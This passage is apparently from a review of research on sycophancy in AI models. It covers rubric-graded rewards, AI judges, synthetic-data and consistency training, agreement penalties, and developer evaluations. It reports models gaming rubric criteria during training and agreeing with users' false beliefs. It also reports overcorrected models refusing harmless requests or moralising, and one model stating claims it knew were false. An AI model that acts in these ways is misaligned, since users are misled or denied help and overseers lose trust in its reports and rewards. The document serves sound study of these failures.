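The flu example shows another weakness of a general criterion. Suppose a rubric has an essential criterion about the facts, an important one about clear organisation and an optional one about warmth. Both answers are clearly organised, but only the agreeing one is warm. The table shows how the rewards vary with the wording of the factual criterion and what the judge believes.

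| Factual criterion | Judge's belief about antibiotics and flu | Correcting answer | Agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Says antibiotics don't work against flu" | Either | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "Contains correct information" | Knows they don't work | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "Contains correct information" | Thinks they work | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| None | Either | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the judge follows the rubric faithfully but, like Ana, believes the false answer is correct, so it gives that answer full marks. A principle that puts truth first can reduce b to zero in the error formula, but it leaves the term (1 − k)s, where k is now the share of questions on which the judge knows the truth. Current models know that antibiotics don't treat flu, so the problem arises on questions that are as hard for the judge as this one is for Ana.

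A specific rubric lets a judge grade answers without knowing the subject, but whoever writes the criteria must know it. One medical question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric makes that lower dose an essential criterion, so a judge with no medical knowledge could check for it. If the rubric's author had known only the formula, the same judge might have rewarded the 780-unit dose.

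AI-written rubrics do leave out important facts. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a poor answer that earned the full reward because the rubric lacked a necessary factual check, as in the last row of the table. In another case, the rubric contained the right criterion but defined it too loosely.

Training makes such gaps worse, because the model gets many chances to find them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that models trained on medical and science rubrics learned to satisfy the judge used in training, but a stronger judge's scores showed that their answers had not improved. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, and leaving out 30 to 50 per cent worked best. This makes it harder for the model to exploit any one flawed criterion, but it can't supply facts missing from the rubric.

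Most criteria also reward an answer for including something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 90 per cent of the criteria in the researchers' own rubrics did this, and only 9 per cent rewarded leaving something out. A model can often meet more criteria by writing more, even if some of what it adds is wrong. The effects were weaker on HealthBench, where about 23 per cent of the criteria concern things an answer should avoid.

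### Whether explicit rules avoid raters' biases

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training models on prohibitions is safer than training them on preferences. A judge can answer yes or no to whether a response breaks a rule such as "don't give instructions for making weapons", without imitating people's overall taste in answers, which includes a liking for answers that agree with them. The paper uses this to explain why Claude, which Anthropic trains with a constitution, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences.

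Claude is weak evidence for this, because the original Constitutional AI method still used human ratings to train for helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2's reward model strongly preferred sycophantic replies to bare corrections. Prohibitions are useful only if someone can predict what needs prohibiting. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about mistakes to avoid from their medical rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that AI models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter.

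An experiment on gender bias gives better support for explicit rules. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's current constitution into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. They then altered some judgements about which job to recommend to a person so that they favoured gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models trained on these judgements passed the bias on to the chat model, which recommended stereotypical jobs more often. Reward models that could use only the criteria passed on very little of the bias. One criterion measured whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none measured which gender it favoured, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

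A preference for agreement is harder to exclude, because the AI judge can introduce it. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues asked three models to rank answers according to it, then worked out how much weight each model's rankings gave to each criterion. To score an answer for sycophancy, a grader compared it with a new answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion. Google's Gemma 3 gave sycophancy a positive weight, meaning it rewarded what the constitution discourages. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

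Because sycophancy had its own criterion, the researchers could see the fault and correct it. They made the criterion's weight negative, chose the highest-scoring answers and fine-tuned each model on them. All three models then changed their feedback less when a user claimed to like or dislike a text. This was also true for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. The user's opinion still had some effect, partly because the grader's scores were imprecise. The experiment measured consistency, so it doesn't show whether the feedback became more accurate.

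OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, likewise discouraged sycophancy but didn't prevent the GPT-4o episode.

### Meta's experiment with rubrics that favour agreement

A rubric can also favor agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much such rubrics affect a model. Their audit of human preference data found only a weak overall preference for agreement.

The researchers started with 3,602 values and groups of values drawn from real conversations with AI models, such as empathy and thoroughness. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each was to make a model sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. The researchers took 200 that scored high and were common in conversations. For each, the model considered 20 pairs of answers and predicted which one a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer. Depending on the value, it predicted the sycophantic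 answer in 55 to 90 per cent of pairs. From the 50 highest-scoring values, the researchers chose 20 that differed in meaning.

Each value had an emphasised rubric, which instructed the judge to prioritise that value, and a suppressed rubric, which instructed it to prioritise the opposite. Claude Opus wrote the emphasised rubrics from a request that didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them rewarded it almost explicitly. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge that followed it would make Ben's choice every time. The suppressed rubric for social harmony rewarded factual corrections even if they caused friction.

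The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on each of the 40 rubrics, and another on a neutral rubric. Each copy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B scored them from 1 to 5 according to the rubric. Training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the researchers didn't use the human votes in those datasets, so differences between the copies can't come from raters.

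After 1,000 training steps, each copy answered more than 3,000 test messages. A separate AI grader counted inappropriate agreement, meaning replies that endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In an earlier check, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

| Rubric used in training | Average rate of inappropriate agreement |
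|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with emphasised rubrics than with suppressed ones, or about 30 extra cases per 1,000 replies. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, followed by narrative integrity (accepting the user's version of events) at 4.66 and social harmony at 3.97. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

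These figures don't show how much sycophancy a typical rubric causes, because the procedure selected values for their tendency to favour agreement. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. The rubric for clinical precision penalised answers that offered vague reassurance instead of accurate information.

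Telling the judge to reward honest correction did little to reduce sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement was only about 1 point lower than with the neutral rubric. The trained model was small and may often have been unable to tell that the user was wrong. A larger model or longer training might give a bigger effect in either direction.

The experiment does show that problems in written criteria are easier to find than problems in votes. A developer who read the social harmony rubric before training would see the problem at once, but finding a similar preference in thousands of votes would take an audit.

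### What AI judges favour

AI judges tend to favour their own output, and a well-written rubric may not prevent this. A judge that does so even when a person's writing is better will train a chat model to imitate its style and its faults. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce this bias, though models trained on similar data may have similar preferences. A preference for AI answers isn't always a mistake, since the law professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues usually preferred them too.

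AI judges also differ on which answers are sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three AI models grade the same 28,402 answers from human preference datasets. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 42 per cent of them for inappropriate agreement, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 31 per cent. Any two of the models gave the same verdict on 71 to 78 per cent of the answers, with a kappa between 0.39 and 0.52. A model trained to avoid sycophancy could therefore turn out differently depending on which judge graded its answers.

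Training amplifies an AI judge's bias just as it amplifies a human judge's. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward learned from people's votes may be reproducing their preferences accurately when it favours agreement, but if a reward meant to check correctness does so, the developer has specified it wrongly.

An AI judge can also be wrong more consistently than a group of people. If 39 per cent of raters believe a medical myth, the others can still outvote them, but a single AI judge that has learned the myth will get every comparison on that subject wrong, and collecting more of its judgements doesn't help. Checking the judge against questions with known answers would expose some of these errors, but only on subjects where the developer already has the answers.

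## Synthetic data and reward penalties against sycophancy

A developer can also leave Ben's ratings unchanged and correct the model trained on them. The developer can either train the model on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion doesn't affect the right answer or add a reward penalty for agreeing with the user.

### Training examples with random opinions

The best-known recipe for such examples comes from Google DeepMind. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, built them from public datasets of labelled texts, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. The method works as follows:

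1. A program turns a labelled text into a true or false claim. From "this movie is great", labelled positive, it can make the true claim that the sentence expresses positive sentiment or the false claim that it doesn't.
2. It invents a user, for example a 69-year-old professor at Stanford, and decides at random whether the user agrees with the claim.
3. It asks whether the model agrees with the claim, and takes the right answer from the label alone.
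4. The researchers ask the model about each claim without the user's opinion, and drop the claims it gets wrong. They did this for 100,000 examples, separately for each model.
5. They mix the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data, in a ratio of five to one, so that the model keeps its other skills.
6. They fine-tune the model for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes for the smallest model and six hours for the largest.

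The random opinions in step 2 stop the model from learning the wrong rule. The table shows how often three simple rules would give the right answer in training.

| Rule the model could learn | If users are always wrong | If users are right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user | 0% | 50% |
| Contradict the user | 100% | 50% |
| Judge the claim | 100% | 100% |

If every invented user were wrong, the model could get full marks by contradicting people. With random opinions, only judging the claim works.

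Step 4 is there because a model can't evaluate claims outside its knowledge. The right answers to those claims are effectively random for the model, and Wei and colleagues expected that training on them would teach it to answer randomly whenever a user stated an opinion.

The filter also limits the method, which is meant for a model that can answer correctly but agrees with a mistaken user anyway. If the model's own answer is that antibiotics cure flu, step 4 removes the examples that could have corrected it.

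### What the training changed

Wei and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Flan-PaLM, with 8 to 540 billion parameters. Some test questions about politics, philosophy or research on language processing had no right answer. After training, the models matched the user's opinion 4.7 to 10.0 per cent less often, depending on the model.

Other questions had an obvious answer. In one, a user claiming to be a mathematics professor agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446 and asked for the model's opinion. Before the training, the three larger models rejected such sums almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards they rejected nearly all such sums either way, although the training examples contained no mathematics.

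The smallest model got worse and accepted every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had passed the filter by guessing. If a model knows 20 claims in 100 and guesses on the other 80, it will get about 40 of those right, so about 60 claims will pass the filter and the model won't know two thirds of them.

One of the two models with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically on the false sums without the filter, but rejected nearly all of them when the researchers removed every claim it had got wrong. The other model of that size also did best with the full filter, while the smallest did badly with or without it. The researchers left the largest model out of this comparison to save on computing.

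The training had little effect on two general benchmarks, where scores changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 per cent. On the opinion questions, sycophancy slowly began to rise again after about 1,000 steps of training.

These tests covered a narrow range of behaviour. Wei and colleagues found little sycophancy of this kind in preliminary checks of ChatGPT and Bard, but in the same year Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants changed their feedback on a text to suit the user.

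### How well the effect carries over

All the training examples used one template, which closely resembled the prompts about language-processing research and the false sums. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the largest improvements came on those two tests, but they also report smaller ones on philosophy and politics. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) describe the same results less favourably, as an average 20 per cent drop in sycophancy on the research questions that did not carry over to philosophy or politics.

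O'Brien, Seto and colleagues later applied the recipe to two of Google's Gemma 2 models in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026). The first three rows of the table show how often each model chose the answer that matched the user's view. The last two rows come from another benchmark, on which higher scores mean the model shifts its position more to suit the user or goes along more with delusional statements.

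| Test | 2B model before | 2B model after | 9B model before | 9B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91% | 49% | 99% | 99% |
| Philosophy | 90% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Politics | 50% | 49% | 74% | 75% |
| Shifting position to suit the user | 4.39 | −0.36 | 4.25 | 5.22 |
| Accepting delusions | 2.90 | 3.52 | 3.00 | 3.55 |

In the smaller model, the training removed the preference for the user's view on research questions and reduced it a little on philosophy. In the larger model, it had almost no effect on any of the three subjects. Both models became more accepting of delusions, which is worrying for a remedy against sycophancy. The paper doesn't explain why the training had so little effect on the larger model. The recipe may need different settings for each model, or the larger model may have learned to resist opinions only when they came in the training template.

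O'Brien and colleagues' own method didn't reduce sycophancy on every test either. They identified the roughly 3 per cent of neurons that best predicted sycophancy, and fine-tuned only those on factual questions to which they had added a user's false belief. In the smaller model, this lowered the sycophancy score on philosophy questions from 90 to 50 per cent. The paper also describes a reduction on political questions, but its results table shows an increase from 50 to 80 per cent.

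### Training a model to match its own answers

Wei and colleagues' method depends on labelled claims. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the model's own answers instead. They asked the model a question with no opinion attached and recorded the answer. Then they added a remark such as "I like answer A" to the question and trained the model to give the recorded answer anyway.

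They also tried a version that penalises differences in the model's internal activity between the two prompts. It measures these differences over the closing words that both prompts share.

The researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMLU exam questions. A user suggested a wrong answer each time. The table shows how often the models avoided it.

| Model | Before | Trained on its own answers | Trained on internal activity | Trained on an older model's answers |
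|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 81.4% |

Both kinds of consistency training helped every model, though Gemini had less room to improve. The source of the training answers matters. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo (last column) made Gemini more sycophantic and cut its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90 to 66 per cent.

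The researchers also tried preference training, in which the model's answer to the plain question was preferred over its answer to the question with the remark. This was the best method for the smallest model, which then avoided 72 per cent of the wrong suggestions. It was the worst method for Gemini, whose rate fell from 86 to 73 per cent.

Consistency training can't correct a model's factual errors. If the model's recorded answer is that antibiotics work against flu, training will teach it to repeat that mistake whatever the user believes.

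Consistency training can also strengthen sycophancy that appears without any prompting. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in models researchers had deliberately given various faults, consistency training suppressed some faults but amplified sycophancy. The effect depends on which behaviours stay stable when the prompt varies. For instance, a model that praises every poem will do so whether or not the user claims to like it, so training for consistency does not discourage the praise. The paper recommends reducing sycophancy by other means first and testing the model again afterwards. It acknowledges that models with artificial faults may not behave like ordinary ones.

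### AI agents that searched for better methods

A human researcher can try only a few of the possible training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for methods. For each of ten failures, including sycophancy and deception, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing methods and testing them on a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark questions.

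The target model for sycophancy was Qwen3.5-2B. Of the agents' methods, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on Wei and colleagues' work. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Raising a score from 60 to 70 per cent, for example, closes a quarter of the gap.

They then repeated the search with restrictions to find out whether the data or the training method mattered more. The table shows the best result from each search.

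| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback on the user's work | Personal disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy's word probabilities | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The first two rows are closest to Wei and colleagues' recipe. Fine-tuning on example answers made feedback less sycophantic but barely reduced sycophancy in the personal disputes, which come from the *ELEPHANT* benchmark. The agents did much better when they could also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gave to each possible next word. The best method first adjusted the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. Each row comes from one search on one small model, so small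 differences may be due to chance.

The overall figure is the geometric mean of three benchmarks, so we can calculate the score missing from the table. The missing benchmark measures whether a model's factual answers shift towards a belief the user has stated, as in the flu example. Even the best method closed only about 8 per cent of the gap on this benchmark. This may be partly because a perfect score requires more factual knowledge than a model this small has.

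The agents' leading methods also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods reduced most of the failures in longer conversations with an AI auditor, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But benchmark scores did not reliably predict results in those conversations. In a further search on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods. The winning method beat the original on the benchmarks, but the model trained with it was barely less sycophantic with the auditor than the untrained model.

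The researchers also collected methods for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human one on all seven. However, the agents had an advantage because they could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the people had to submit their ideas untested.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The approach can therefore work on a large, current model, although the combined score doesn't show how much sycophancy fell.

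### When training makes agreement more common

To set the size of an agreement penalty, a developer needs to know how much training on the reward would increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive this for a user who states a false belief. In the ideal case described earlier, where training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results, the probability of agreeing changes by:

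p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting model's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over its agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the model has two equally likely answers to the message about flu. The one that agrees earns a reward of 1.0, the one that corrects earns 0.5, and β is 1. Then m₁ = e^1 ≈ 2.72, m₀ = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and Z ≈ 2.18. The change is 0.25 × 1.07 / 2.18 ≈ 0.12, so agreement rises from 50 to about 62 per cent.

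With light training, agreement rises if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward, as they did on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested. Under stronger training, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average, so a developer who compares only averages can miss the problem. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, the tenth earns 3, and every correcting answer earns 0.5, the agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.3. Light training (β = 0.1) then lowers agreement slightly, from 50 to 49.6 per cent, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to about 64 per cent, because it strongly favours the agreeing answers that earn 3.

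### Setting the agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reward r, on prompts with a false premise, with:

r − λA

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the premise and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ that just stops agreement from rising is:

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

In the flu example, λ is ln(2.72/1.65), or 0.5. This penalty lowers the reward for the agreeing answer to 0.5, the same as for the correcting one, so agreement stays at 50 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this one changes the result of ordinary training least. For instance, the penalty doesn't alter the model's preferences among correcting answers, so the model should still learn to prefer a clear correction to a confusing one.

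Preventing an increase in sycophancy is a modest goal, because a model may already be sycophantic when preference training begins. The model in the example still agrees with a false claim half the time. A larger penalty, with λ at 2, would reduce agreement to about 18 per cent, but the model would then be further from what ordinary training produces.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. An average can hide increases on particular subjects. Suppose the reward is 0.5 higher for agreement on one prompt and 0.5 higher for correction on another, with everything else as before. Agreement rises to 62 per cent on the first and falls to 38 per cent on the second. The average is still 50 per cent, so the formula sets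 the penalty to zero.

The penalty also requires a program that can tell whether an answer agrees with the user. An answer might explain how many tablets to take and when, without ever endorsing the claim about antibiotics. If the program failed to count this as agreement, training would make such answers more common. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector will make mistakes and that a model can learn to exploit them.

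They tested how rewards affect agreement but did not train a model with the penalty. They think sycophancy would be fairly easy to reduce with a reliable detector. It is still uncertain whether the model would keep the other benefits of feedback training.

### An earlier test on poems

Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty in 2024. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to tell sycophantic answers from others. The probe gives each answer a sycophancy score S, and the new reward is r − λS, where r is the original reward. They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as r across a trial set of answers.

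They tested this by asking a chat model for feedback on 300 poems. For each poem, the user expressed no opinion, claimed to like it, or claimed to dislike it. The researchers measured how often the feedback was more positive than the no-opinion feedback when the user claimed to like the poem, and subtracted the same rate for when the user claimed to dislike it. Rates of 80 and 30 per cent, for example, would give a gap of 50 points. The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and negative for one that contradicted it.

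The chat model wrote up to 32 answers to each request, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the gap widened with the original reward but narrowed with the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues cite this as empirical support for a single penalty, but it is only a partial test. Papadatos and Freedman selected among existing answers and never trained the chat model on the new reward, so the model could not learn to fool the probe. They also didn't measure whether the feedback became less useful, leaving that to later work.

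### Contradicting users who are right

A model that has learned to resist users may also resist those who are right, and since most claims that users make may well be true, even a slight tendency to do so can cause many errors. Suppose 90 of 100 users make a true claim and 10 make a false one. A sycophantic model agrees with five of the false claims and wrongly disputes one of the true ones, which makes six errors. After training, it agrees with only one false claim but disputes nine true ones, which makes ten errors. At these proportions, the rate of wrong agreement has to fall by nine percentage points for each point that the rate of wrong contradiction rises to keep the total number of errors the same. However, errors may differ in severity, since agreeing with a dangerous medical claim may do more harm than disputing a harmless true one.

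Several of the tests above could not have detected this problem. In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic test, every sum was false, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored 100 per cent. They considered adding correct sums, but the models could not reliably recognise correct sums as correct even when the user gave no opinion. Their training examples did include users who were right, which should discourage automatic contradiction.

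Irpan and colleagues had users suggest wrong answers in both training and testing. A model could do well on such questions by learning to avoid whatever answer the user suggests. The researchers also checked accuracy on ordinary questions, but those contained no user suggestions.

*A Few Bad Neurons* reports results that hint at overcorrection. One of its tests describes a disagreement between the user and a friend, and a positive score means the model tends to side with the user. After training on data like Wei and colleagues', the smaller model's score fell from −0.28 to −1.82 and the larger model's from 1.21 to −0.89. Both models ended up favouring the friend, which is no better than favouring the user.

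An agreement penalty causes the same problem if the developer can't tell which premises are false. Suppose a user correctly writes that antibiotics don't work against flu, and an answer that confirms this earns 2 points more than one that disputes it. If β is 1 and the two answers are equally likely before training, the trained model confirms the claim 88 per cent of the time. A penalty of 0.5 on all agreement would lower this to 82 per cent, and a penalty of 2 would lower it to 50 per cent. To penalise only agreement with false claims, the developer needs a reliable way to check whether a claim is true.

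The best safeguard so far is to train on both users who are right and users who are wrong. Chen and colleagues' agents did this in their most successful method against deception, which used pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by disputing everything. Evaluators can use the same design and report separate error rates for each kind of user.

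Training against sycophancy can do other damage. Chen and colleagues selected a method for correcting each of ten failures, including sycophancy, and every selected method lowered the model's score for following instructions. They rejected methods that clearly harmed general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

They also had agents train a larger model, GLM-4-32B, against ten failures at once. The best method that passed all the checks closed 17 per cent of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another closed 64.5 per cent, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused harmless requests more often.

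## Judging from finished models whether the remedies worked

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing in a small model. A company that releases a chat assistant usually applies several remedies at once, and outsiders can test only the result. Developers publish results from their own tests in system cards or model cards, documents that accompany a new model. The sycophancy scores they report have mostly been improving, but a better score can have several explanations.

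### What a sound test needs

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that an answer is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as stating a belief. The answer must shift towards that cue. The shift must also make the answer less sound, for example by leaving out a correction the user needed. A model that changes its answer because the user supplied good evidence is therefore not sycophantic. The researchers have tried the rule on only 48 examples.

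An evaluator can detect a shift in the model's answers by asking paired questions that differ only in the user's stated opinion, as in the reversal test. To judge whether the shift did harm, the evaluator has to know whether the user was right. The test also needs cases where the user is right, to catch overcorrection, and questions with no stated opinion, to measure how often the model is wrong without one.

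The following table shows what happens when one of these parts is missing. The four models are invented, and half of the users' claims are true.

| Model | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Agrees overall | Wrong when the user gives no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Disputes everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Ignores the user but knows less | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
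| Knows the facts but sometimes defers | 100% | 20% | 60% | 2% |

An evaluator who counted only agreement would rank the model that disputes everything first, and would rank the fourth model below the third, although the fourth makes half as many mistakes. Counting only agreement with false claims would make the third and fourth models look the same. But the third needs better knowledge and the fourth needs to stop deferring, and only the last column shows this difference.

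Bhattacharjee and colleagues built this distinction into the AI grader they used at Meta. It gives each claim one of seven validity labels and sorts each reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The grader counts a reply as inappropriate if it passes over a false claim, but not if it confirms a true one, even though the confirmation scores higher for agreement, at 6. Claims that rest on faith or values have their own label, so the grader doesn't have to call them true or false.

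For personal advice, evaluators can compare models with people instead. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues found that eight models accepted the user's framing of a problem in 90 per cent of their replies, while people who answered the same questions accepted it in 60 per cent. The gap was wider for emotional validation, which appeared in 76 per cent of the models' replies and 22 per cent of people's. The researchers don't treat the human answers as correct, so these gaps measure only how far models depart from ordinary human advice.

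### Meta's test of 14 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used their grader to compare 14 models, from older ones such as GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message makes a claim and tries to win agreement, for instance through flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority.

When the models had no other information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. If the grader scored a reply to every message, those rates correspond to about 6 and nearly 1,600 replies. Some Claude models were near the bottom of the range.

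The researchers then added context that an assistant with a memory might have: a one-paragraph profile of the user, a long earlier conversation, or both. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
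| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

The average rate without a profile was roughly 22 per cent, so adding the profile raised it by about a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to what the profile revealed about the user. Personal conversation raised the rate even when it came from a different user.

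A profile can be evidence for a user's claim. If a user claims to be a good writer and the profile mentions a prize, agreeing is more reasonable than it would be without the profile, but the validity labels stay the same. Such evidence can't explain much of the rise in agreement with plainly false claims.

Models also agreed more when users signalled that they did not want to be contradicted. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2 per cent for these users, 16.6 per cent for moderately open ones and 14.0 per cent for those who welcomed disagreement. The three groups sent different messages, so some of the gap may come from the claims themselves. The comparison with profiles is stronger because it used the same messages throughout. Higher stakes did not reduce the effect of adding a profile, which raised inappropriate agreement by 6.99 points on high-stakes messages and 6.94 on medium-stakes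 ones.

These results make any remedy harder to judge, because a developer could train a model to resist false claims, test it on messages without a user profile, and then release it with a memory feature that undoes part of the gain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could withhold or rewrite the profile when a task calls for correcting facts. This would require no change to the ratings or the training.

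The researchers labelled every claim in SycoDrift as invalid, contested or unverifiable, so a model that challenged every message would get a perfect score. A rate of 0.18 per cent is impressive only if the model also agrees with users who are right. The exact rates depend on the grader too, since AI graders differed by up to 11 points when they judged the same answers from human preference data. The researchers invented the users and wrote their messages to provoke agreement, so the rates don't show how often the models give in to real users.

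### Developers' own sycophancy scores

OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5 on real traffic. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists the preliminary results as a 69 per cent fall in prevalence among free users and a 75 per cent fall among paying ones. Real conversations are more representative than invented ones, but you can't tell from a relative fall how common the problem still is, since a drop from 10 to 3.1 per cent and one from 1 to 0.31 per cent are both falls of 69 per cent.

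Anthropic uses simulated conversations instead. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions. An AI investigator talks with the model in a wide range of scenarios, and an AI judge scores each session on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition".

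The judge scores sycophancy in nearly every session, including those where it is unlikely to arise, so a model's average score depends on the mix of sessions. Suppose a model scores 6 out of 10 in sessions likely to elicit sycophancy and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.5 if a tenth of the sessions are of the first kind and 2.0 if a fifth are. Anthropic therefore says that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models that have been through the same audit.

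In that comparison, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models, but it was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for a model that is too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic also reported that sycophancy and hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 since Sonnet 4.6, with wet-blanket responses as an exception. A lower sycophancy score may therefore come with some overcorrection, at least in tone.

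Mythos 5.1 did worse than recent Claude models on MASK, a related test of whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or a developer's instructions. It did so more often, mostly because it followed instructions to make claims such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified these claims as false but treated them as harmless. That is closer to Ben's mistake than to Ana's, and a sycophancy score that covers only unprompted praise and agreement would not capture it.

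Google DeepMind publishes some of its safety results as changes from the previous model. According to *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the model performs about as well as Gemini 3.6 Flash on safety and tone and rarely refuses without good reason. A reader can't tell from such a comparison how good either model is, or from a pleasant tone whether a model corrects its users.

Even tests that give absolute scores may rank models differently. Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on personal advice and found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic. An earlier study, which used questions with known answers, had found it the most sycophantic of the models it compared.

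### Developers' own factual-error scores

OpenAI has used an AI grader that can search the web to measure factual errors in responses to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The AI news site Aigazine reports the following results.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

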